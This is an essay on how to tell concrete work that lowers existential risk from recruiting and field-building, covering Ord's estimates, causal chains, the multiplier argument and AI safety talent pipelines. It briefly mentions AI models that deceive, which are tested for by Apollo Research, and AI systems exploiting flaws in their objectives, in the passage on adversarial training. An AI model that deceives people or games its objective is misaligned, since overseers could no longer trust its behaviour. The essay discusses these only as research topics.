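# Finding concrete work that lowers existential risk

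## What is object-level work on existential risk, and what is meta-level work?

Existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. A catastrophe that left millions of survivors would still count if they could never rebuild a civilisation, or if they lived from then on under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could remove. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves first considers a definition based on extinction alone. She rejects it partly because humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, and the worry is about extinction that comes early.

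Object-level work on existential risk directly changes a hazard, its spread, or people's ability to survive it. A hazard is something that could cause the catastrophe, such as an asteroid, a pathogen or an AI system. Engineers who build a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid do object-level work, as do programmers who write software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against the genomes of dangerous viruses so that suppliers can refuse dangerous orders. Meta-level work helps only by leading other people to do object-level work, usually through recruiting, training or fundraising. When it adds people, skills, money or institutions to a field, those who do it call it capacity building or field-building.

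Much of both kinds of work comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Its longtermist wing, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future, is a particular source. The movement also puts real effort into its own growth. *Building effective altruism*, a topic page on its online forum, gives student groups, articles and social gatherings as examples. These can lower the risk from a pathogen only indirectly, depending on what the students do afterwards.

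### Ord's estimates

How much risk is there to lower? In his book *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord put a number on each hazard for the next hundred years. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, an essay on how research in that field could do good, lists them:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals do not match human ones | 1 in 10 |
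| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics that arise naturally | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

These estimates are one person's judgements. An insurer can work out the rate of house fires by counting past fires, but humanity has never died out, so there is no frequency to count. For the same reason, nobody can directly measure whether a project has lowered the risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, collects Ord's caveats. He describes the numbers as personal, warns readers not to take them as precise or completely objective, and offers them only to show the right order of magnitude.

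Estimates of existential risk still influence a lot of thinking about what to work on. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, so by his estimates, a project that removed one hundredth of the AI risk would do as much as one that eliminated the risk from nuclear war. Critics think his figures for AI and engineered pandemics are much too high, and anyone who agrees with them will rank projects differently.

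### From an activity to a lower risk

A theory of change is an explicit chain of steps from an activity to the final outcome, along with the assumption behind each step. The activity is what people spend their time and money on. Its outputs are its immediate products, such as a warehouse of equipment or a report. Intermediate outcomes come next and are observable steps toward lower risk, such as a changed decision or an installed safeguard. The final outcome here is a smaller chance of extinction or permanent collapse.

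Suppose an organisation wants to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, the people who keep water, power, food and hospitals going. Its founders fear a pandemic so severe that these workers die or stay at home, the services stop, and society collapses permanently. Suppose also that this pandemic comes. Six links then connect the founders' money to the survival of civilisation.

1. The organisation buys respirators and has working ones on the day. This assumes that the rubber and the filters last for years in storage.
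2. Officials release the stock in time. This assumes that they recognise the danger before most essential workers are ill, and that someone can still drive the lorries.
3. Workers wear the respirators. This assumes that they trust them and can stand them for a whole shift.
4. The respirators keep the pathogen out. This assumes that it travels mainly through the air, and that workers do not catch it at home instead.
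5. Enough healthy workers turn up to keep the services running. This assumes that protected people will leave their families and go to work.
6. The services prevent a permanent collapse. This assumes a pandemic bad enough to cause one without the stockpile, and not so bad as to cause one with it.

The equipment in the warehouse is the output. Links 2 to 5 are intermediate outcomes. An evaluator could watch for each of them, and could test some in advance by asking a few hundred nurses to wear the equipment for a twelve-hour shift.

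If each link has a 70% chance of holding once the links before it have held, which sounds fairly optimistic, the chance that all six hold is 0.7^6, or about 12%. A plan can therefore fail nearly nine times in ten even when each step is more likely than not to succeed.

The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each link. If each link has a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain holds 53% of the time, but at 50% it holds less than 2% of the time. The 12% is not a forecast, since nobody knows the true figure for "workers leave their families and go to work". The calculation is more useful for deciding which links to work on. Raising one link from 70% to 90% lifts the whole from 12% to 15%, whereas a link that turns out to be at 10% limits the whole to 10% at most, however strong the others are. The calculation is also crude because it treats each link as either holding or breaking,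 when in practice half the workers might wear their respirators and half the power stations might stay on. Even a 12% chance of preventing the collapse of civilisation could be well worth the price of the respirators.

The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and it can be small even when all six links hold. Suppose the organisation buys a million respirators, but the health ministry would otherwise have bought 600,000 of them itself. Then the organisation has added only 400,000. If the ministry would have bought the full million two years later, the organisation has added two years of protection. Sometimes the effect is zero or negative, as when officials see a private stockpile, conclude that someone has dealt with the problem, and cancel a larger order.

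A charity that teaches university students about pandemics, in the hope that one of them will found such a stockpile, depends on the same six links and at least three earlier ones. The course has to reach people who would not have entered the field anyway. Some of them have to choose a job in it over their other options. One of them has to start the stockpile and get it funded, when nobody else was about to do so. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, all nine hold about 4% of the time.

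So each link added in front takes away 30% of what was left, and three links take away about two thirds. The charity's course would need to produce about three such attempts at a stockpile to match the expected result of one attempt by its own staff, which a good course might well do. This is the basis of the multiplier argument, the claim that bringing several people into a field does more good than working in it oneself. The corresponding danger, which people in the movement call the meta trap, is that a field fills with recruiters and nobody does the object-level work, such as buying respirators.

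### Snodin's question

On 11 February 2023, Ben Snodin asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone in the longtermist community had reached the end of such a chain. Snodin, who now writes as Benedict Bruckamp, once led the Existential Security team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He wanted the best examples of object-level work, by the longtermist community or at least inspired by it, that had "concretely and legibly" reduced existential risk. "Legibly" here means that an outsider can see how.

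He was writing for a sceptical friend who doubts that people can improve the long-run future by deliberately looking for chances to reduce existential risk. He therefore ruled out cases where people had lowered the risk with no longtermist motive, because they meant well and happened to be in the right place. He expected history to hold decent examples of this, but they would give the friend little evidence about whether deliberate searching works. He also excluded achievements like getting many people to think seriously about the subject, which were meta-level and not very concrete. Asked why he wanted to know, he said he wanted accurate beliefs about how tractable the work was and hoped to make the case to others.

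The question drew four answers. The longest was about AI safety. Its writer conceded that the field had no settled methods, that the danger came from systems more powerful than any that existed, and that research often takes years to visibly help anyone, but still offered five candidates.

- Researchers understood the possible threats from advanced AI better than before.
- Interpretability research, the attempt to find out what goes on inside an AI model, was fairly legible, since the basic case for it makes intuitive sense.
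- Most of the leading AI companies had teams for safety and for governance.
- Those companies commonly used structured access, in which users reach a model through a controlled service and never hold the model itself.
- Some researchers on misuse had moved to the companies and might be putting their own advice into practice there.

Another respondent pointed to *Future Proof*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They said it had influenced UK policy at the highest levels, and cited as evidence that the government's National AI Strategy closed with a section on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). Somebody else named *Our Common Agenda*, which the UN Secretary-General released in September 2021, because it used longtermist language and proposed institutions to represent future generations. The remaining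 answer was that researchers had worked out how to scale up foods that do not need normal sunlight or harvests, for use after a nuclear war that darkened the sky. These foods were protein grown on natural gas or hydrogen, seaweed, leaf protein, and cold-tolerant crops moved to new places.

Snodin replied only to the AI answer. He wrote that he found it hard to tell whether the items had reduced existential risk, and that this might be because he did not understand well enough how AI would cause a catastrophe. He also had the impression that some people who knew the subject thought technical safety work could not achieve very much at present.

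His difficulty applies to the other three as well. The two policy answers stop at an intermediate outcome. A think tank's report may have changed a government strategy, but the strategy is also a document, and officials still have to act on it. The person who cited the UN report did not claim that longtermists had brought it about. The food research comes closest to what he asked for, since its results bear on whether people would survive, but others would have to build the factories and have not done so. Its proponent cited a survey and a poll as signs that the work had already reduced existential risk, but these measure what respondents believe. On AI, the writer admitted that the companies' safety teams might be just another case of getting people to think about the problem, which the question had excluded.

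Other commenters questioned whether the effect was good or bad. One thought it easy to argue that longtermists had raised the risk from AI, because their money and talent had helped to build DeepMind and OpenAI. Another replied that this was far from easy to argue, because without the early writers on AI risk, someone who cared much less about safety might have started a similar company a few years later. Their disagreement is close to what philosophers call cluelessness, which means having no good grounds to say whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

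Any list of this kind may omit some of the most relevant work because, as Snodin noted, that work could involve information too dangerous to publish. He invited people to write to him privately. Four forum answers over three and a half years are also a small sample. But these readers wanted to find examples, and they mostly found research and influence work, which takes some thought to classify as object-level or not.

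### Where the line runs

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, take a formula from safety engineering that fits the definition of object-level work closely:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. In their example, the owners of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build the plant far from any town (less exposure), or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Screening DNA orders makes the hazard rarer, and the respirators lower vulnerability. If nobody can say which of the three terms a project's own product changes, the project is probably meta-level.

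That works for equipment but less well for research. Hendrycks and Mazeika account for this by giving AI researchers a questionnaire with separate entries for direct and diffuse effects. Direct effects are those on hazards, vulnerabilities, and the particular ways a system can fail. Diffuse effects work through contributing factors, such as how seriously an organisation takes safety, what safety features cost, whether anyone reports near-misses, and what the rules require.

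Most papers turn out to have both. One of their worked examples is a paper on adversarial training, a method that makes a neural network sturdier by training it on inputs that an adversary has altered to fool it. As direct effects they list lower vulnerability and less danger that an AI system will exploit flaws in the objective its designers gave it. Among the diffuse effects they put safety culture, with the remark that the paper builds the field by creating a metric. So a piece of mathematics and code counts partly as field-building. They also report that the method reduces accuracy and raises training costs, and that for such reasons most real-world image classifiers do not use it. Even the direct effect, then, waits for a developer to decide that the protection is worth the price. (Some of the completed questionnaires concern the two researchers' own papers, so one should read them as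 a case for the work, though the form does include an entry on how the work could make things worse.)

They would have reservations about the six-link chain. They think it is simplistic to require that all work reduce risk directly, because accidents in complex systems come from feedback loops and many interacting causes, and insisting on a direct path from the work to the failure leaves out remote and indirect causes. This is a good reason not to treat 12% as a prediction, but a weaker reason to excuse indirect work from explaining how it reduces risk. "This improves safety culture" is still a claim that certain people will decide differently at some point, and a funder can reasonably ask which people and when.

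Counting those decisions is a better test than any label, because object-level and meta-level work differ in how many other people's decisions stand between the work and the hazard. Once a spacecraft has hit an asteroid hard enough, nobody else has to decide anything. With the respirators, officials must choose to release them and workers must choose to wear them. The course depends on those same choices, and before them on students' choice of career. No particular number of decisions divides object-level work from meta-level work. The count alone can also mislead, since one decision by a president can be harder to get than ten thousand by nurses.

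Applied research with a known goal sits near the object-level end. Dafoe gives the search for a COVID-19 vaccine as an example of what he calls the product model, in which the value of research lies in the answer it produces. He thinks this model seriously understates the value of research on AI governance, the study of how people and institutions make decisions about AI. In his field-building model, research builds up assets that later help someone, such as a chief executive, general or diplomat, get an important decision right. These assets include the written answer, the researcher's competence, a reputation that gets her included in important discussions, a network of colleagues, and junior people whom the project has trained and tested. He guesses that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For technical AI safety, he guesses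 that the written product accounts for a larger share of the value, though still less than half.

He gives no derivation for the 80%, and he was arguing for investment in his own field. His historical argument is stronger. In 1945 and 1946 officials tried to put nuclear weapons under international control, and the outcome depended on espionage, Soviet and American bargaining, and the temperaments of particular men, details that no one could have planned for years earlier. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed technically brilliant people to write it, and it fared badly once a poor advocate took it over. A supply of prepared experts with access to those in power would have helped. But Dafoe adds that producing good research may still be the best way to build a field, and that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent.

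Strategy research is further from the hazard. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson define it as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. They place it after research on values and before tactics and implementation, with each level informing the next. Strategy covers questions such as how to divide money among existential risks, while tactics covers questions such as how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI, though they describe the boundary between the two as gradual. A strategist's finding that funders have neglected engineered pandemics protects nobody until a funder believes it and pays someone who then builds something. Rozendal and colleagues see this distance as partly an advantage, because other people have time to catch a mistake in a strategy paper, whereas a clumsy approach to the wrong minister may be hard to undo. They were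 introducing a new organisation for strategy research when they wrote this, but the point about errors seems right, since distance from the hazard weakens both good and bad effects.

Policy advocacy shows why work that depends on a longer chain of decisions can be the better choice. The programmer who writes DNA-screening software needs suppliers to install it. A campaigner for a law that makes screening compulsory needs legislators to pass it, civil servants to write workable rules, and suppliers to comply. Her work is well towards the meta-level end because it depends on more decisions. But if she succeeds, the law binds every supplier in the country, including those who would never have installed the software by choice. Dafoe makes a similar point about cancer, where policies against smoking can do more good than money for chemotherapy, although chemotherapy acts much more directly on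 the tumour.

A public warning leaves even more to others, because the person who gives it does not choose who acts on it. In 1913, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched what they might do to world politics. According to Dafoe, this helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee, and act on, the need for global control to avoid an arms race. Szilard was well suited to act on the warning, but the arms race still happened. If the commenters under Snodin's question are right, warnings about AI even helped to inspire some of the companies now building it.

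Grantmaking is meta-level by definition, because money reduces risk only through the work it funds. But a grant to a warehouse for a fixed number of respirators comes close to buying them directly, while a grant to the student course funds the start of a chain of nine links. To compare the two, a funder may draw up a cost-effectiveness estimate, a calculation of how much risk reduction a sum of money is expected to buy. To do so, she has to accept every assumption behind each project and also assume that the project would not have found the money elsewhere.

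## When is recruiting others worth more than doing the work oneself?

Someone who could do direct work may achieve more by persuading others to do it. Bergal (2026) gives the simplest version of this multiplier argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. A person could spend a few weeks on direct work, or spend them persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of his career. Because recruiting him takes so little of her own career, she nearly doubles what she achieves in her lifetime. Bergal calls this the naive case. It assumes that the friend agrees and that he would otherwise have spent his career on something less useful. Bergal also has a stake in the argument, since she funds recruitment and training at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

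Courses and student groups reach many people, most of whom carry on as before. For a recruiter of that kind the argument is a product of five terms:

Years of work gained = people reached × share who change career × share who would not have done so anyway × relative quality × years left to work

Relative quality is how much a recruit gets done in a year, as a fraction of what the recruiter would have done. The years left to work run until the recruit retires or changes career, or until the work stops mattering because the catastrophe has happened or the danger has passed.

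In an invented example, a biosecurity researcher takes a year off to teach a course on pandemics. She reaches 100 students, and 5% of them change career. Half of those five would have done so anyway, which leaves 2.5. Each gets 0.6 as much done as she does, so the course adds the equivalent of 1.5 extra workers, and she loses one year of her own research. If H years remain when the course begins and the recruits start work a year later, they have H − 1 years to work. Recruiting adds more work than it takes away when 1.5 × (H − 1) is greater than 1, which means more than about 1.7 years must remain. With ten years remaining, the course adds 13.5 years of work in exchange for the one she gave up.

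| Change to the example | Extra workers | Recruiting wins if more than this many years remain | Years of work gained if ten remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| She reaches 20 people, not 100 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 1% change career, not 5% | 0.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| A tenth would not have done so anyway, not half | 0.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Relative quality is 0.1, not 0.6 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
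| Recruits start after four years, not one | 1.5 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| The first four terms are all half as large | 0.09 | 11.7 | 0.8 |

With ten years to go, recruiting is still worth more than doing the work oneself if any one of these terms falls well short of expectations, but not if all four fall slightly short, because halving each one divides the result by sixteen. A recruiter who is a bit too hopeful about each term can easily get the wrong answer, and she has few ways of finding out, since she can count how many people attend but has to guess at most of the rest.

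The formula doesn't account for recruits leaving. If a tenth leave the field each year, the 13.5 years fall to about 9. The formula also counts the year of research she gave up as one year, but it may have been worth more, since research trains junior people and builds networks, as Dafoe argues, and so is partly recruitment.

### The meta traps

In 2015 Peter Wildeford (then writing as Peter Hurford), who later co-founded Rethink Priorities, warned that effective altruists might take this reasoning too far. He supported meta-level work and donated to it, but he worried that the movement could end up doing little else, and he described five ways this could happen.

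1. The chain breaks somewhere. He had once helped to fund a version of the following plan: pay someone to find volunteer mentors, who would advise new student groups, whose members would join the movement, graduate, and give to good charities. If any step failed, nobody would benefit.
2. The organisations turn inward. At college he used to joke about a "Club Club", whose meetings would be entirely about finding new members for Club Club.
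3. Donors use meta-level charities to avoid deciding which object-level problem matters most.
4. People go on preparing for too long. A woodcutter who spends all his time sharpening the axe fells no tree, and nobody knows how much time there is.
5. They overlook object-level work as a way of recruiting. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, put its effort into the research and very little into marketing, and the donors came anyway, a large foundation among them.

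Ben Todd, who ran the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that people at meta-level organisations already knew all this. He thought the open question was whether the movement did too much meta-level work or too little. He estimated that this work took less than 5% of the movement's resources and guessed that the best share was 10 to 20%. Wildeford was aiming to split his own donations equally between meta-level and direct work. If the whole movement had done the same, meta-level spending would have grown tenfold.

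A commenter then added up the budgets and got about $3.2 million for meta-level work and $62 million for direct work, which supports Todd's figure. But most of the $62 million went to charities recommended for work on poverty or animals. The commenter also counted every existential-risk organisation as direct, but called this debatable because many of them did research and persuasion and had no object-level organisations beneath them. Todd's 5% could therefore be right for the movement as a whole even if most existential-risk spending went to meta-level work.

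The following year Rohin Shah, who was running a local effective altruism group, explained how recruiters come to overrate themselves. His example was Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. It claimed to have raised $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Both figures were averages over all its past work. An organisation normally does its most effective work first, so the next dollar it spends raises less than the average. Shah said he wouldn't be surprised if, on the pessimistic assumptions, that dollar raised less than a dollar.

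He was also worried about double counting. Suppose Alice meets effective altruism through a student group, attends a workshop, takes careers advice and signs two pledges, and as a result does $2,000 worth of good. Five organisations have each spent $1,000 on her. If she would have dropped out without any one of them, each can truthfully say that it turned $1,000 into $2,000, even though together they spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 worth of good. Each has entered 100% in the formula for the share who would not have changed career anyway, so adding their results together counts Alice's $2,000 five times.

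Shah also pointed out that a group with a target for pledges can get more of them by offering free food and applying a little social pressure. Many of the students who sign will soon forget about it, so the average pledge does less good.

He disagreed with Wildeford about the inward turn, which he thought unlikely because each organisation's plans end in somebody's object-level work. He also thought the danger of broken chains was limited, because a recruiter usually backs many people and they don't all fail together. If ten recruits each have an independent 10% chance of producing something useful, the chance that at least one does is 65%. This depends on their failures being independent, and ten people who learned the same mistaken theory on the same course will probably fail for the same reason.

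### Work that nobody can name yet

Recruiting is also attractive when people don't know which direct work is best. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible for people centuries later but knows no game theory, cosmology or computer science. If he devotes his life to one concrete problem, he'll almost certainly pick the wrong one. Someone in the same position today might do better to leave behind people, money and institutions that can help solve the right problem once it becomes clear.

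Suppose today's best project has a one in five chance of addressing something that will matter, and that ten more years of research will let people choose projects with a three in five chance. A year of work done then is worth three done now, provided the catastrophe hasn't happened by then. That's a decent reason to save money or train generalists.

Flexibility is a weaker reason to recruit people, because anyone recruited in 1800 died long before nuclear weapons were built. Tomasik suggests that his altruist work on things that outlast a career, such as peace, wisdom, and institutions that help people cooperate. Flexibility can also be hard to train for directly. One of Shah's readers asked whether a movement would rather have, in ten years' time, people with a decade's experience of recruitment or a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. The specialists would probably be more useful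 in an emergency, and they would have gained their expertise by working in their fields rather than by recruiting. Waiting for better information also gains little when the hazard is already known and somebody has a workable defence, as with screening DNA orders.

### What people in the field say brought them there

Bergal thinks the doubtful premise is that anyone can reliably change other people's careers, and most of her evidence is about that. In 2020 and 2023 her team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff of AI companies and of policy and technical organisations. The surveys asked them to list the four most important influences on their career, without suggesting answers, and allowed responses like "my partner".

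In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. Of the 329 people in her count, 82 (25%) named a university group, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours, and 38 (12%) named effective altruism conferences. Another 37 named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could cause human extinction.

She concedes several biases. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the recruiting organisations themselves, which know the people they helped. The respondents knew who was asking, so they may have had her grantees in mind. The answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and she warns against treating them as current.

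A larger problem is that the team surveyed only people who had ended up in the field or close to it. Estimating the share who change career would also require knowing how many students went to the same groups and then entered unrelated careers. Respondents who named a group among four influences might also have done the same work without it. The survey is good evidence that people who now do this work encountered recruitment programmes, but it provides no number for the second or third term of the formula. It also measures only changes of career, which are an intermediate outcome. The team did not ask respondents how much those careers had lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

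The individual stories that Bergal collected are more informative, though she admits they are somewhat cherry-picked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, says that it "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers for about three months. Evidence of a counterfactual effect is rarely clearer than this, but Hobbhahn also credits a personal grant that removed his excuses, a mentor who encouraged him, and the philanthropists who provided the starting capital. As in Alice's case, the whole of Apollo could be credited to any one of these.

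Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks her friends at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, which led her to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, who also made grants there, says he would probably have entered the field anyway, and that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. These effects are smaller than adding a whole career. If all five career changers in the invented example would have arrived six months later anyway, the course adds 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 years of work, however many years remain. That is still more than the researcher's one year, but far less than 13.5.

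### Fellows and vacancies

MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes. It counts 446 fellows over four years and reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. In its previous call for applications, the 80% figure covered only alumni who had graduated before 2025, so it left out those with the least time to find a job.

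Eighty per cent is impressive, but these people already wanted such jobs, and MATS selected them from a large pool. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers. Many of the successful applicants would presumably have done well without it. A fairer test would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and see how many work in the field three years later. MATS scores and ranks its applicants, so it could probably do this. If 60% of them did work in the field, the programme would have changed the careers of roughly 20 fellows in every 100 and sped up or improved some of the others.

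In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni also described how the fellowship had helped them. According to the analysis, successful and engaged alumni were overrepresented among those who replied. The most common answer was better technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills make a person more useful wherever she works, but a stronger CV helps her win a job that someone else would otherwise have had, so part of her gain is not a gain for the field.

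The value of recruiting depends on whether the field is short of people or short of positions for them. The organisers of a new programme for generalists estimated in April 2026 that about twenty research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while seven fellowships for other kinds of work would take around 300. In their experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or chief of staff can attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the basic requirements. The organisers were promoting their own programme as a remedy, and their claim about manager and chief of staff vacancies rests on anecdotes from organisations they don't name.

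Other sources suggest the same, however. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, who described plenty of talented juniors but a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. Since each senior person can mentor only a few others before the quality drops, organisations hire people who need almost no supervision, and they can't grow much faster even when they have the money. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that the managers it spoke to also most wanted people who could lead work on their own. In *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, one person's tally of public vacancies at eight organisations, 46% of the job titles were explicitly senior. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes operations and management as neglected because they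 seem less exciting than working on the problem directly.

This matters a lot for the multiplier argument. If an organisation can supervise three juniors and has thirty good applicants, a recruiter who finds another at most replaces the third-best applicant with a slightly better one, without adding a worker. Suppose the recruits in the example are each worth 0.6 of a worker but displace people worth 0.55. Each then adds 0.05, so the course adds 0.125 of a worker instead of 1.5, and recruiting is worth more than doing the work oneself only if more than nine years remain. Recruiting one experienced research manager raises the limit, because several of the waiting juniors can then start.

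The organisations may have caused part of the shortage themselves. A reader responding to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* argued that they can't define what they need, so they write poor job descriptions, and that they make no visible effort to learn from research teams in established industries. One of the organisers of the programme for generalists, giving a personal view in reply to a different critic, wrote that a programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, and that people who don't understand the field well tend to get them wrong. Both could be true of different jobs, since an accountant needs much less background in AI than someone who chooses which research to support.

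Bergal goes further and suggests that many of the people the larger safety organisations are now hiring would have more impact if they instead founded a capacity-building organisation or joined one early. She admits that this is her intuition and that she has no rigorous way of comparing the two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told her that people who are able to do this should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many were able to. He found it very unclear whether MATS or Redwood had found the better way to increase the amount of safety research. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt agreed that people undervalue capacity building, and would mainly like researchers to spend more of their own time on it. For an experienced researcher, that seems the easiest advice to defend, because mentoring is what the field most lacks, and a few hours of it a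 week take far less time than a year of full-time capacity building.

### If little time remains

Anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has less reason to recruit. A commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to outdo the best human experts in 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who took up AI safety in the year after the comment would never catch up with the leading AI systems at research. In the invented example, a recruiter with two years to go gives up one year of their own work and gains 1.5 years of work from a recruit. If half the recruits contribute nothing, the average gain falls to 0.75 years, which is less than the year given up.

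Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. She conceded that the objection has some force against programmes for school pupils, though another commenter said that even pupils sometimes take less than a year. If the recruits start after six months, the same two years yield 2.25 years of work, and half of that is still slightly more than one. But Bergal was relying on examples she had seen, and the quickest recruits are also the most memorable. For someone who thinks two years remain, the choice is close enough that their own talents should probably decide it.

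A related worry, which applies even if no catastrophe is near, is that AI will take over junior research jobs. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They said that experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. If AI comes to do much of alignment research, the remaining humans will need judgement about what to work on, which people usually acquire through years of the junior work that is disappearing.

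One answer is to recruit people for work other than research. A second commenter argued that very little of the good that people do in AI safety comes from their research, and that more comes from helping others understand the situation or making it easier for governments and companies to coordinate. The sceptic answered that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, but agreed that this applied much less to policy and communications. Some programmes are adjusting. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, but it also moved to three cohorts a year, which will send even more junior researchers to the same few supervisors.

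Another commenter thought the shortage of people would soon get worse because staff of the AI company Anthropic were likely to give large sums to AI safety, and the money would achieve nothing without people to spend it on. Since a training programme takes time to set up, the commenter thought work on one should begin before the money arrives.

### Recruits who speed AI up

A person who learns about powerful AI on a safety course may decide to build it. Such a recruit has a negative relative quality in the formula, because their work brings the hazard closer. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job (a job making AI systems more powerful). At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if one capabilities researcher undoes the work of more than eight safety researchers. The commenter thought that one safety researcher instead offsets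 perhaps 100 capabilities researchers, or at least 10.

The usual argument for such numbers is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. Another commenter gave the example of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme sends 500 people to each side, the ratio improves from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. This is persuasive if the ratio is what matters, but the programme has also added 500 people to capabilities research. If AI arrives sooner because of them, everybody working on safety has less time, so someone who cares mainly about when AI arrives will count the programme as a loss.

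The labels are also uncertain. A third commenter pointed out that some alignment research makes today's models more reliable, and so more useful and profitable, without solving how to control much more capable ones. If so, some of the eight people counted as doing alignment work belong partly in the other group. MATS published no definitions alongside the ratio, and Bergal's belief that most programmes have an extremely favourable ratio is a general impression.

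The most serious objection came from a commenter who wrote that efforts to spread concern about existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count, the commenter argued, capacity building has probably done much more harm than good so far, but the commenter wasn't sure that they should count. Snodin's readers had debated the same point three years earlier, and one replied that somebody less careful might have started a similar company anyway.

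Bergal instead replies that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with creating a large community that worries about catastrophic risks, and she thinks the world would be worse off without that community. She doubts that the movement made AI arrive much sooner. Even if it did, she doubts that people would have used the extra years well, because they would have had less warning of the same dangers. She adds that new recruits can't speed up AI much now, because so much money is going into it for other reasons.

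Her last point is probably right, but it doesn't settle the historical question. Answering that would require knowing by how many years the early advocates sped up AI development, and what people would have done with those years. Nobody in the exchange estimates either. Averages are also a poor guide here. If three or four of the people whom the early writers inspired went on to found leading AI companies, those few may have had more effect, good or bad, than everyone in the 2023 survey. A count of career changes would still record each of them as a success.

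Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, found it plausible, though not obvious, that the net effect of capacity building so far is strongly negative. Like Bergal, he insists on counting benefits as broadly as costs, and he sees great value in having a group with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons. But he rejects a single verdict because he thinks some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. He roughly judges programmes by where their recruits end up. He thinks programmes do harm if they mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and do good if they put people where the main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A safety job at a leading AI company is a doubtful result by that test, and MATS includes jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind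 and OpenAI in its 80%.

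## Why is it hard to show that any work has lowered existential risk?

Nobody can check whether existential risk fell when a MATS fellow took a safety job at Anthropic. An existential catastrophe has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. If the risk did fall, many people contributed, which makes it hard to credit any one piece of work. The steps an evaluator can observe may improve while the risk stays the same. In some cases nobody knows whether the work did good or harm.

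### Counting something that has never happened

Suppose someone wants to confirm from experience that the risk of extinction is below 0.1% a year. If it were exactly 0.1%, the chance of surviving n years would be 0.999^n. She can rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence once survival would have been only 5% likely:

0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk of existential catastrophe is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% a year, and ruling that out would take roughly 1,640 years. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, which it won't, since people have had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years and the tools to design a virus for much less.

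Showing that a project changed the risk is even harder. If a project immediately halved a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.1%, the chance of a century without a catastrophe would rise from 90.5% to 95.1%. Someone who began 50% confident that the project had this effect rather than none would be 51% confident after a century without a catastrophe.

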